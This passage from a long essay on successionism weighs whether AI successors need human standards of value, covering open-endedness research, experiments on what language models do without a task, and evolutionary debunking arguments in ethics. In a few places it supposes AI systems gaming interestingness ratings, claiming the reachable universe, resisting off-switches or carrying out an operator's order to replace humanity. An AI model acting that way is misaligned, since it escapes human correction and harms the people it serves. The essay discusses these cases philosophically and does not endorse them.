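The main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The researchers picked 15 tasks as interesting, then added 1,023 impossible tasks and 90 boring ones, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, and so on up to ten. They ran similar tests in BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, and in AI2-THOR, a simulated kitchen where GPT-4 invented the tasks and wrote code to check whether the agent had done them. The table shows the median number of tasks the agents learned across ten runs.

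| Environment | Tasks chosen at random | Learning progress only | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, OMNI learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 for learning progress alone. It did almost exactly as well as a version that used a perfect list of the interesting tasks.

This shows that borrowed human judgement is useful, but it is weaker evidence that nothing else would work. The researchers decided which Crafter tasks were interesting, and the boring ones were nearly copies of them, so the language model only had to recognise repetition. The rival method measured progress on each task separately. OMNI wasn't tested against Schmidhuber's formula, which measures progress on the agent's whole record. Under that formula, an agent that could already collect five pieces of wood would probably get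 little reward for learning to collect six.

The language model's ratings of what is interesting may not stay reliable either. Zhang and colleagues expect that a machine trained hard to get high ratings would find tasks that the model wrongly rates as interesting. They suggest continuing to ask people which tasks are interesting.

### Novel and learnable, but to whom?

A year later, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a definition of open-endedness that covers evolution, science and machines. According to Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a system is open-ended for an observer if the things it produces are both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the item the system produces at time T, after seeing only the items up to time t. The two conditions are:

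- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

E stands for the average over random outcomes. Under the novelty condition, an observer who stops learning will always meet something more surprising later. Under the learnability condition, seeing more of the past always makes any given future item easier to predict.

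A television showing noise and a coin tossed forever both fail the novelty condition, because once the observer knows the odds, nothing gets any harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, it fails the learnability condition, because watching the old channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one.

Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is observing it. Hughes and colleagues picture a system that designs aircraft. A mouse could never learn from the designs, an engineering student could learn from them for years, and an alien who knew everything about flight would find nothing new in them. The system is open-ended only for the student. Likewise, human experts kept being surprised by the Go program AlphaGo and learning from its play, but an observer who already knew perfect play would never be surprised.

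Hughes and colleagues give two practical reasons for calling humans the "pre-eminent" observers for AI research. People want machines to produce things they value, and nobody can safely oversee discoveries that no human can follow. These are reasons for humans to choose human observers, but they don't make other observers wrong. The definition allows any observer, including an AI that watches its own work.

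Hughes and colleagues leave open whether all reasonable observers would agree about which systems are open-ended. Observers would eventually agree if their predictions all came to approximate Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones. But the definition also depends on how error is measured, and they say that this is where interestingness enters. A student reading a physics paper tries to predict the results and ignores the font, while a typographer might do the reverse. Even if both predicted perfectly by the same method, they could still disagree about what is worth predicting.

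*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) defines open-endedness as an agent's ability to keep acquiring information that keeps improving its performance. This definition doesn't need an outside observer, but someone still has to decide what counts as performing well. A paperclip maximizer could meet the definition in a world where its factories can always be improved.

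### Do the newer systems still need humans?

Most of OMNI's successors rely even more on models of human taste. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), a language model invents tasks and writes the code for the worlds they take place in. The system then compares each new task with the most similar old ones to determine whether it is interestingly new. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) uses a model trained on images and text to search simulated worlds for ones that stay interesting to a human observer. In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), a model proposes what should evolve next based on what has evolved so far.

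*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) describes a more independent system, which writes its own measures of interestingness as short programs and uses them to decide which mathematical ideas to develop. But it keeps the measures that produce the most external reward, and it doesn't choose that reward.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI works, but think it is the wrong approach for a machine meant to improve itself. An AI may learn most from different things than a human would, because the two know different things and learn in different ways. They allow that all general intelligences might eventually share one idea of what is interesting, but don't think anyone can assume that today's language models have reached it.

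Even copying human taste is harder than it looks. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and human judges largely agreed about which images were interesting, but when asked directly, both called nearly every image interesting, which left little room for disagreement. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared people and language models as judges of mathematics problems. The models that agreed most with people about human-written problems were not reliably the ones that agreed most with them about AI-written problems. That is worrying for anyone who wants a machine to apply human taste to unfamiliar material.

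The most detailed evidence about what people find interesting comes from mathematics. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, studied Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked proofs. Its contributors list some theorems as main results, and others have names or appear on lists of famous theorems. Gangloff scored every theorem on features a computer can calculate, such as the length of its proof and the number of fields the proof draws on, and fitted a formula to people's choices. Given two theorems from the same field, one listed as a main result and one not, the formula ranked the listed one higher 78% of the time. For theorems with names or on famous lists, the figure was 83%.

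The formula did about as well as a language model that could read the proofs, except on the famous lists, where the language model did better. A single set of weights accounted for 91 to 99% of the formula's success across the three kinds of choice. Algebraists and probabilists did not have separate tastes. The shared taste favours theorems whose proofs are deep, wide-ranging and long compared with their statements. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, takes one line to state and more than a hundred pages to prove.

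An alien could calculate length and depth too, but Gangloff learned how much weight to give them from human choices and measured them in a library that humans had organised. All the judges were human, so Gangloff claims only that mathematicians share a taste, which they may have learned from each other. One result is also slight evidence against the idea that any mathematician would arrive at the same taste because it is useful. The number of later proofs that use a theorem predicted poorly whether people had singled it out, ranking pairs correctly only 58 to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

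### What language models do without a task

All these systems pursue novelty because someone programmed them to. Researchers can run a different test on language models by looking at what they produce when a request is open-ended.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers from each model to each request. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, up to a maximum of 1. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from different companies used the same phrases to advertise an imaginary phone case.

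In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that the scores exaggerate the problem. Of the pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32% still scored above 0.8 just because they answered the same request. Pairs in the original data scored that high two to three times as often, so this doesn't explain all of the sameness. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. But they could get more varied answers by changing the prompt, and neither team asked humans, many of whom might also have said "river".

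The experiment is also weak evidence about whether the models care about novelty, because each answer came from a separate conversation in which the model couldn't see the other 49. Fifty people answering in separate rooms might also repeat each other, and that wouldn't show that they liked repetition.

Long conversations are a better test, because a model has access to what it has already written. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published observations of two copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other, with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes the main finding that in 90 to 100% of interactions the copies quickly turned to philosophical questions about consciousness and themselves. In Asterisk's interview *Claude Finds God*, an Anthropic researcher recalls that basically all the conversations in an early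 experiment moved from consciousness to spirals of gratitude, and then to something like what the company calls "spiritual bliss".

This happens with more than one model. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that conversations between copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached a similar state within the first half and stayed there, while other models' conversations didn't. Each model's conversations tended to end in the same region even when they started from different points.

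A conversation that always ends in the same place isn't open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition, at least for anyone who has read a few such conversations. It looks a little like the future without boredom that Yudkowsky feared, though nobody knows whether these models experience anything. But the set-up may explain much of this, since two people who had to keep talking, could do nothing else and tended to agree might also run out of things to say.

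Models with more to do behave differently. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave six models a memory, a way to message a human operator and no task. Each model had three runs of ten cycles and began each cycle with its notes from the one before. In seven of the 18 runs, the model set itself a project. One began by reading up on ant colonies and ended by designing and debugging a new search algorithm. In four runs, the model experimented on itself, for instance by predicting its next action, which it got wrong. In the other seven, it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

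The prompt described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so exploring was a way of following instructions. It therefore doesn't show what successionists hope for, a mind that begins to investigate things as soon as people leave it alone. The models also tended to repeat their own habits. All three runs of GPT-5 produced projects and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy. This consistency is less surprising because Szeider had set the randomness of their answers close to zero.

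Szeider thinks the patterns probably come from the training data, and the same caution applies to all these experiments. Human writing is full of people pursuing discoveries and people comparing time to a river. A language model that acts curious may have picked this up from us, so unlike a curious octopus, it doesn't count as a separate origin of curiosity. A language model that repeats itself also doesn't show that minds without human ancestors would be dull.

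### Must the standard come from humans?

One could read this history as showing that machines have to get their sense of what is interesting from humans. Researchers spent three decades trying to define interest in formulas, which led machines to seek out televisions and trivial variations. OMNI did better by using a model of human opinion. This reading fits step 2 and suggests that a successor would need a good deal of human taste to produce a future that successionists would admire.

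But engineers want results that people will value, so they have a reason to use human judgement even if other standards exist. A publisher's decision to hire human editors doesn't show that only humans can recognise a good book. And the formulas that failed most clearly, such as rewarding prediction error, were crude. On this view, human text is just the easiest source of a standard that other minds could reach by themselves. Compression progress gives that idea some support, since it explains a good deal of human curiosity without referring to humans.

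The locked boxes are a problem for this more generous view. They satisfy the formula completely, so the formula leaves out whatever makes people prefer physics to decryption. The missing quality might be one any wise mind would come to appreciate, such as a physical law's ability to explain many things at once, or it might be a human preference. We can't tell which from the formulas' failures, because a standard can be hard to write down whether or not other minds would share it.

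A better test would be to let a machine explore mathematics without human text and develop its own measure of what is interesting, then compare the theorems it ranks highest with the ones mathematicians single out. Gangloff notes that a few systems do learn a measure from their own exploration, but that nobody had made this comparison. If the two lists matched, the same taste would have arisen separately in humans and in a machine, although a sceptic could still point out that humans chose the axioms and the machine's rewards. If they didn't match, successionists would have to decide whether they still wanted the machine's mathematics.

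## Does it count against a value that it is human and evolved?

Even if the love of complexity, novelty and growth is human in origin, as the critics say, that counts against it only if learning where a value came from gives people a reason to doubt it. A successionist could fairly object that parents' love for their children is human in origin too, and hardly anyone trusts it less after reading about evolution.

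### When an origin discredits a belief

Rejecting a belief just because of where it came from is a mistake called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing, when he pictured a snake biting its own tail. Dreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but other evidence showed he was right about the ring.

Some origins do discredit a belief, though. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, imagines people who disagree about why their cult leader is so great, and then discover that they believe in his greatness only because of brainwashing. They can't just go back to their disagreement, because they no longer have any reason to think he is great at all. He might still be great, but brainwashing would have produced the same belief about any leader.

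An evolutionary debunking argument holds that a belief about value is unjustified because evolution would have produced it whether or not it was true. The argument therefore needs more than the fact that a value evolved, and sometimes a value's history counts in its favour. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 2002 that every society needs to value truth and truthfulness, and that a purely natural history of those values could vindicate them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*. For example, learning that honesty spread because people have to rely on each other gives no one a reason to be less honest.

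### Street's Darwinian Dilemma

The best-known debunking argument comes from Sharon Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. Her target is realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of everyone's attitudes, including the attitudes people would have after thinking as carefully as they could. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what humans value.
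2. If there are independent truths about value, that influence is either unrelated to them or related to them.
3. If it is unrelated, most human judgements about value are probably mistaken.
4. If it is related, selection must have favoured ancestors who could perceive these truths, but there is a better scientific explanation of what happened.
5. So realists can't give an acceptable account of how evolved values relate to the truth.

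For the first premise, Street points to judgements that people make almost everywhere, such as that survival is worth pursuing, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should help those who help us. Creatures that believed the opposite would have left few descendants. She thinks people inherit simpler inclinations rather than opinions. Selection shaped these inclinations, some of which chimpanzees seem to share, and they influenced the judgements people reach when they reflect. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might feel that they ought to kill other men's infants. Street admits that these evolutionary explanations are speculative and that her conclusion depends on their being roughly right.

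The third premise is that selection has pushed human values in directions that have nothing to do with the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. She doesn't think people can correct their course by reflecting on their values, because they can only test a value judgement against other value judgements. If evolution distorted all of them, reflection is no more reliable than selection.

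The fourth premise compares two explanations of why people think they should look after their children. On the tracking account, the belief is true, and ancestors who recognised its truth did better. On what Street calls the adaptive link account, ancestors who held the belief looked after their children, and so left more descendants. The second explanation is simpler because it doesn't need any independent truths about value. It is also clearer, since it is hard to see how failing to notice an independent moral truth would harm an animal in the way that failing to notice a fire would. The adaptive link account also explains why people tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Many people now think this tendency is wrong, so a realist can hardly explain it by saying that our ancestors saw it was right.

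Street concludes that value depends on the attitudes of those who value things, not that nothing matters. On one version of this view, a person has a reason to do something if the judgement that they do would survive a thorough comparison with all their other value judgements. Evolution supplied many of the attitudes people start from, and what is good for them to do depends on those attitudes, so it is no coincidence that the two match. People can still be mistaken about what they have reason to do if they haven't thought it through.

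A common reply to Street's argument is that it proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma (2011)* describes the worry that if evolution undermines realism about reasons for action, it also undermines realism about reasons for belief. Most people find it much harder to accept that what counts as evidence depends on our attitudes. If what counts as evidence doesn't depend on them, something must be wrong with the argument, though the reply doesn't show which premise is false.

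### Growth and loyalty face the same argument

The adaptive link account explains the love of growth well. Curious animals find food and ambitious ones gain territory, so evolution would probably have given humans some liking for discovery and expansion whether or not these are good in themselves. Natural selection did not act on opinions about distant galaxies, so Faggella's hope for potentia would have to come from older likings, extended by reflection and culture.

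But the wish for humanity to survive has the same kind of history. Street uses the adaptive link account to explain, among other things, the widespread view that killing a human is much more serious than killing another animal or a plant. Natural selection seldom favours loyalty to a whole species, but it does favour loyalty to relatives and to companions who reciprocate. People have since extended that loyalty to billions of strangers. A critic who dismisses the love of growth because it evolved must therefore dismiss loyalty to humanity as well.

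Successionists might hope that the evolutionary argument counts more against their opponents' values than against their own. Kahane points out that evolution explains some beliefs about the good life more easily than others. The belief that pain is bad is perhaps the easiest to explain, since an animal that enjoyed injuring itself would be unlikely to survive for long. The belief that the best life consists of ascetic contemplation of deep truths is among the hardest. A love of growth that takes no account of comfort or family seems closer to this contemplative ideal than loyalty to one's own kind does, so it might survive an argument that discredits loyalty.

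If a belief loses its justification whenever evolution explains it well, the belief that suffering is bad should be among the first to lose it. Successionists who relied on this argument would have a reason to fill the universe with growing minds, but no reason to care whether those minds were in agony. Kahane also distrusts confident claims that evolution *can't* explain a belief, which he calls "just not so stories". People's opinions about which beliefs evolution explains tend to fit suspiciously well with the moral views they already hold.

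### Which beliefs might survive?

Some realists accept that evolution discredits many moral beliefs and look for one that it does not. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) defend the principle of universal benevolence, which they take from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. It holds that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's.

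De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that we should expect evolution to have produced concern for oneself and one's relatives, but not equal concern for everybody. They think the principle of equal concern more likely comes from reason. Reasoning evolved because it was useful, but humans can also use it to discover truths that don't help anyone survive, as they do in advanced mathematics. The two philosophers trust a moral intuition more if it still seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers have reached it independently, and if neither evolution nor any other process unconnected with truth explains it.

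This principle appeals to successionists because it gives no special weight to being human. If an AI can be well or badly off, its good counts as much as a person's. But the principle doesn't imply that complexity or growth is good. De Lazari-Radek and Singer admit that universal benevolence doesn't specify what is good for anyone, and Kahane thinks this undermines their argument. Someone who believes that everyone's good matters equally, but has no justified beliefs about what is good for anyone, doesn't know what to do. If they add the belief that suffering is bad, they are relying on a belief that evolution explains at least as easily as it explains love of family.

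Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, points out that pure egoism also passes Lazari-Radek and Singer's evolutionary test, because selection favours creatures that care about their relatives as well as themselves. Even if selfishness was useful to our ancestors, so was arithmetic, and nobody doubts that 7 + 5 = 12 for that reason. Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, argues that a belief doesn't become reliable just because it has no evolutionary explanation.

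Crisp has nevertheless moved closer to their view. He imagines one planet whose inhabitants waste value for no reason, and another whose inhabitants willingly sacrifice their own good for others. The first group seems less rational to him, so he is less confident that it matters *who* benefits than that it matters how much good there is. A successionist could use this against loyalty to humanity, but would still have to show that an AI civilisation contained more good than a human one. The example also assumes that everyone already knows what value is.

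Other realists defend evolved beliefs more broadly. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account fail, so evolved moral attitudes could track moral facts. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realism without assuming that evolution selected for true moral beliefs. He considers both possibilities for a moral claim, such as that pain is bad. If pain is bad, evolution happened to lead humans to a true belief when it made animals dislike pain because pain usually accompanies injury. If pain isn't bad, many human values are badly mistaken, but they would have been mistaken even if nobody had thought of the Darwinian Dilemma.

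Philosophers disagree about whether someone can defend the belief that pain is bad by assuming that it is. Kahane notes that we can't show that our eyesight is reliable without relying on perception either, so forbidding all such assumptions might leave us knowing almost nothing. But if this method is legitimate, everyone can use it. A successionist can say that growth is good and that evolution happened to make people like it, and an opponent can say the same about the survival of humanity. The method protects both beliefs from Street's argument but gives no one a new reason to hold either.

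### Nozick and Hurka on complexity

Successionists could turn to Robert Nozick for a positive reason to think that something like complexity is good in itself. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he proposed that things are valuable in themselves largely to the extent that they have organic unity. A thing has more organic unity when its parts are more varied and more tightly unified. A good painting unites many shapes and colours, and a good scientific theory unites many facts. Nozick thought that ranking things by organic unity would roughly reproduce the familiar order of people above other animals, animals above plants, and plants above rocks.

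Organic unity suits successionists better than most of the mathematical measures of complexity. It requires both variety and unity, so a record of coin tosses scores low for lack of unity and a string of zeros for lack of variety. Organic unity also fits the taste Gangloff found among mathematicians, who favour theorems with short statements and proofs that draw on many fields.

Unlike those measures, organic unity has no formula, so someone has to judge how varied the parts are and what unifies them. Some of its apparent implications are also hard to accept. If a paperclip maximizer ran mines, power stations and shipping routes on a thousand planets, its empire would seem to have a great deal of organic unity, because the parts would differ enormously but serve a single aim. Anyone who still thinks the empire is nearly worthless is using their own judgement to correct the theory.

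In *Perfectionism* (1993), Thomas Hurka starts from human nature and argues that a good life develops the capacities essential to humans, including physical capacities and the use of reason in thought and action. He judges knowledge partly by how general it is and how much it explains, so understanding gravity is worth more than knowing how many grains of sand are on a beach. He judges achievement partly by how far its aim extends across time and how many of a person's other aims it organises. A successor that explained the universe and carried out projects lasting millions of years might do far better on these measures than any human.

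But a theory about developing human nature doesn't obviously apply to a machine. If we extend it to say that every kind of being does well by developing its own nature, then a paperclip maximizer would do well by making paperclips. We could avoid that by saying that reason is good in any being, but then we are no longer appealing to human nature and have only the judgement that reason is good.

Both philosophers test their theories against human judgements about examples. Nozick supports organic unity by showing that it matches rankings people already accept. Hurka chooses a definition of human nature partly by asking whether the capacities it picks out seem worth developing. If human nature were whatever is unique to humans, it might include lighting fires and killing for sport, and few people think those make a life better.

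In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore tried to remove the human observer by asking readers to compare a beautiful world with a heap of filth, supposing that nobody would ever see either. He thought it plainly better that the beautiful one should exist. But his readers are still human, and they have to picture the worlds to compare them. Street's discussion of pain suggests why this matters. In her example, a patient takes a miracle drug and comes to enjoy a sensation that used to hurt. It isn't plausible that the sensation is still bad for the patient, so the badness of pain seems to depend on someone minding it. The value of growth may similarly depend on someone caring about it.

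Nozick and Hurka rely on examples, but this isn't a special weakness, because people who think that pain is bad or that human lives matter rely on the same kind of evidence. Still, successionists can't claim that these philosophers discovered the value of complexity without consulting human judgement.

### The human prejudice

Successionists can reply that if the love of growth is parochial, wanting one's own species to keep the future looks even more parochial, because that wish is human in content as well as in origin. Singer and others call favouring a being because of its species "speciesism", and compare it to racism and sexism.

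Bernard Williams answers this comparison in *The Human Prejudice*, a lecture published posthumously in 2006. He denies that there is a cosmic point of view from which anything is important or unimportant. So he thinks people who feel insignificant in so large a universe are confused, because they believe humans fail a test of cosmic importance that doesn't exist. Humans are important to humans, and someone who rescues people from a burning building because they are people doesn't have to believe that humans have cosmic importance.

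Williams also thinks that loyalty to humanity works differently from racism. When racists had to justify themselves, "because he's white" was never enough, so they invented false claims about intelligence or character. But "it's a human being" serves as a reason by itself, and people don't usually support it with claims about human abilities. He adds that people who suffer racism can challenge it, whereas other animals can't ask for a justification or understand one.

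Williams's argument counts against successionists as much as it helps their opponents. He considers the claim that it is simply better for culture, intelligence and technology to flourish. He replies that people are right to care about cultural development, but that caring about it is "just another expression of the human prejudice". If they wanted to admire evolution from no particular point of view, he says, they might choose the insects for their astonishing variety. This is close to the modern charge against successionism, although Williams was discussing vegetarians and insecticide.

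Near the end of the lecture, Williams imagines that benevolent aliens arrive who run peaceful societies much better than humans do. They offer to remove human prejudices and some of humanity's cultural peculiarities. Some people want to accept, and others resist. Williams then supposes that the fair-minded aliens conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. People who had tried to rise above every human loyalty might have to agree, and if they hesitated, they couldn't be sure that their hesitation wasn't another prejudice. He thinks only one question is left: "Which side are you on?"

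The question is powerful, but it doesn't show that everyone must choose the human side. *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, a set of notes on the lecture, objects that critics of human privilege don't need a cosmic point of view either. A person who says humans are no more important than other creatures is also judging from a human point of view. Likewise, a successionist can give up cosmic language and say that, as a human, they care more about the growth of mind than about their species. Williams himself concedes that appeals to group loyalty often come with lies and violence.

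Williams's argument also leaves room for newcomers. In a summary of the lecture, which *Bernard Williams (2013)* reproduces, he says people have to argue from what they care about and "consider who might belong with 'us'". He wrote that no other creature on Earth could argue back, and AI systems that can argue make that assumption much less safe. Being able to argue doesn't make an AI one of us, but Williams would have had to consider whether it belongs.

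### Partiality without a theory

Some opponents of successionism accept that they can't justify a definition of value that requires biological humans, but don't think they need one. They say they simply prefer their own kind, much as they prefer their own families. They wouldn't agree to have their relatives sterilised or killed so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, even if the replacements were better by every impartial measure.

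Someone with this kind of partiality could still accept a slow transformation of humanity in which each generation approved of the next and nobody was replaced. But suppose chimpanzees had farmed llamas, and the llamas had become wise and good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and taken over the planet. The llamas' virtues wouldn't make them the chimpanzees' descendants, and a chimpanzee could reasonably have objected.

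But people don't endorse every preference that evolution gave them. Many people have an urge to hurt those who oppose them and work hard to restrain it. Defenders of partiality therefore have to explain why people should endorse loyalty to humanity rather than restrain it too. One answer is that cruelty conflicts with most of what people want, while love of one's own kind usually doesn't. But that love could also conflict with what people want if a world reserved for humans left no room for conscious AIs who would have enjoyed living in it.

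A bolder version of this partiality is territorial. On this view, people don't have to justify their goals, and they may defend their part of the universe without proving in neutral terms that they deserve it, just as nobody has to give up their home because another occupant would make better use of it. This is an appealing reply to anyone who demands that humanity justify its existence.

But the same permission seems to cover everyone else. The founders and employees of AI companies could refuse to listen to arguments against their projects, because they too have goals and a business to protect. An AI could claim the whole reachable universe as its territory. If all parties are equally entitled to defend whatever they desire, the strongest will get its way, and that may be an AI. Yet if defenders of territoriality rank some desires above others, they have started to say what has value, and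 an AI might one day have more of whatever they name.

They can avoid part of this problem by distinguishing defence from attack. A rule that everyone may protect what they already have doesn't allow an AI to seize the galaxy, or a company to endanger people who never agreed to the risk. That rules out the most obvious abuse, but it is now a moral rule for everyone, so it needs its own justification. It also wouldn't stop humans from gradually losing control through trades and contracts that violate nobody's property rights.

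Williams quotes a starker position from the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who wrote that he would fight an attacking tiger to defend himself, not his rights. On that view, humans can resist AIs without a rule that binds AIs. But they also can't complain that an AI that resists them is doing wrong.

### An argument for "Galaxy-brain Gavin"

Another approach is to persuade successionists by appealing to values they already hold. In online debates, "Mundane Mandy" is a nickname for someone who wants her friends and family to live good lives in their biological bodies, and "Galaxy-brain Gavin" is a nickname for someone who cares about the long-term flourishing of intelligence in whatever form. One argument is that even Gavin should want humans to stay in charge.

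The argument starts from the long record of improvement that led from the first living things to modern civilisation. AI has a much shorter record, and humans have done most of the work of improving it. The argument then uses the Lindy effect, a rule of thumb that things that have lasted a long time will probably last much longer. For example, if we observe something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 50% chance that it will last at least as long again as it already has. That would give humans, who have existed for about 300,000 years, an even chance of lasting another 300,000, and a 70-year-old technology an even chance of lasting only another 70.

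Great intelligence might not make up for the lack of an essential trait. If we replaced all ants with new ants that were as clever as pigeons but had no instinct to dig nests, leave scent trails or look after their young, the new ants would soon die out. They would be much cleverer than the old ones, but not clever enough to work out what the old ones did by instinct. An AI that replaced humanity might similarly lack some trait that nobody knew was essential. It might change itself too little and stagnate, or too much and lose what had made it successful.

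The Lindy calculation is weak evidence. It favours bacteria over humans by a factor of about 10,000, and its result depends on what we count as having lasted. If AI trained on human writing is a continuation of human culture, it shares some of humanity's long record. The ant example is more persuasive as a warning than as a forecast, because a pigeon-brained ant can't study how other ants survive, while a superintelligent AI could study humans indefinitely.

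Gavin could also keep humans alive as a source of fresh ideas without leaving them in charge. That might not help if the AI stagnated because of its own values, since it might refuse the changes it needed. So the argument gives Gavin a good reason not to let an AI destroy humanity while it is uncertain whether the AI can flourish alone. But on these grounds humans matter only as insurance. If Gavin became confident that the AI would keep growing without them, he would no longer have this reason to spare them, and Mandy's family would be no safer than before.

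### What realists and antirealists can conclude

For a moral realist, neither a value's human origin nor the agreement of all humanity settles whether it is truly good. A realist who thinks debunking arguments work should lose confidence in the value of growth and the special importance of humans, and probably in the badness of pain too. Most realists would rather reject the arguments. They can then believe that growth is good in itself, but to convince anyone else they have to defend growth directly, for instance by saying whether a universe with more knowledge and less happiness would be better. Their opponents have to defend the importance of human survival in the same way.

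If all values depend on someone holding them, calling growth a "human value" is a weak objection, because humans can hold only human values. Successionists can still want growth. But neither they nor people who care more about humanity can tell the other group that it has overlooked the true good, unless that group's own values, thought through, would lead it to agree.

Successionists and humanity's defenders can both still make mistakes by their own standards. A successionist who claims to care only about growth, but would be horrified by a brilliant civilisation in constant misery, cares about more than growth. Someone who rejects all favouritism towards groups may have to choose between that principle and their loyalty to humanity. Kahane thinks strict impartiality is very hard to defend on a view like Street's, because partial feelings are such a large part of what most people start with.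 That helps humanity's defenders more than successionists, but only as long as people keep those feelings.

The two views also have different implications for carrying out succession against most people's wishes. A realist successionist could say the majority was mistaken about what is good, but would still have to argue that being right entitled them to act without consent. An antirealist successionist could say the majority was mistaken only if those people's own values supported succession. Otherwise, one group would just be imposing its preference on everyone else.

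## Are successionists asking for aligned AI under another name?

A successionist who values growth presumably wants the successor to value it too. Steps 5 and 6 of the charge are that this amounts to wanting an aligned AI, and that the only remaining disagreement is about which human values should count. But Sigal Samuel's definition of successionism in Vox includes the belief that it is wrong even to align AI with human values. The charge and the definition can both be right, because people use "aligned" in several senses.

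### Four senses of "aligned"

An AI can be aligned with its operator's wishes, with what people want now, with what they would want on reflection, or with what is good. Suppose the head of an AI company orders its most powerful system to replace humanity with machines. An AI aligned with its operator would obey. One aligned with what people want now would refuse, since most people want to live and want their children to inherit the world. One aligned with what people would want on reflection would have to work out whether they would approve if they knew more and thought about it for longer. One aligned with what is good would have to work out whether replacement was good, and might go ahead even if humans would never agree, however long they reflected.

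Yudkowsky's own hopes depend on what people would value after reflection. In *Cosmopolitan value*, a page for the website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2017) considers what people would value if they knew more, were more intelligent, and had changed themselves in ways they thought right. Such people might decide that an alien civilisation they had once found bizarre was worth as much as their own. So an AI that followed humanity's reflective wishes might create a future that people today would find very strange.

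An AI aligned with what people would want on reflection might also forbid things that many people want now. Some opponents of successionism want people always to be free to have children without enhancing them. On reflection, most of humanity might decide that having unenhanced children was a form of child abuse, if those children suffered far more than enhanced ones. The AI would then side against parents who would have been protected by an AI aligned with people's present wishes.

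Being aligned is also different from being under control. The physicist Anthony Aguirre said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that parents are aligned with their children and try hard to keep them safe, but children don't control their parents. Employees may disagree with everything their chief executive believes and still follow orders. When Sutton complains about people who want a button for switching AIs off, he is objecting to control. He could want AIs to turn out kind and still object to the button, as a parent would with a child.

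So a successionist can reject control, and reject alignment with what people want now, but still want an AI aligned with the good. Faggella does. He told the podcaster John Koetsier, in *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, that a worthy successor won't come automatically, and that people can't just run "the first thing that smells like strong AI" on a huge number of chips and expect it to spread value through the galaxy. Alexander goes a little further in *Should The Future Be Human?*, arguing that building a successor to be proud of takes the same kind of work as building one that people could trust to decide humanity's fate.

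Step 5 is therefore right about Faggella if "aligned" means aligned with the good as he sees it. But its description of what he wants is too narrow. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI*, he gives two arguments for letting potentia grow. The first is that growth uncovers new goods. A sea snail can't want romantic love or oil painting, and when creatures could sense only light and dark, an observer might have concluded that there was nothing left to discover. Faggella finds it hard to believe that humans have discovered every good. The second argument is that more capable life is harder for an asteroid or another species to destroy.

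In both arguments, growth is a means to an end. It leads to goods nobody has thought of yet and keeps life going long enough to find them. So Faggella isn't asking for a machine that maximises growth, and would presumably be disappointed by one that kept growing without finding anything worthwhile. But he still needs a standard for what is worthwhile, or he couldn't say that anything the successor found was good.

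### Five futures

Comparing whole futures is a good way to find out what standards people hold. The five below are examples, and we assume that each lasts forever.

1. Paperclips fill the universe, and there are no minds.
2. Random noise fills the universe, and there are no minds.
3. One blissful moment repeats everywhere in identical copies.
4. Conscious AIs that would seem alien to us keep inventing things. The last humans died peacefully long ago.
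5. Humans live well in a culture that never changes.

None of the people below has ranked these futures, so their rankings are inferences from what they have written or said.

A selectionist accepts whatever wins the competition to survive. If paperclips won, a selectionist who was truly indifferent to paperclips would not object. This person would rank all five futures equally and wait to see which one happened.

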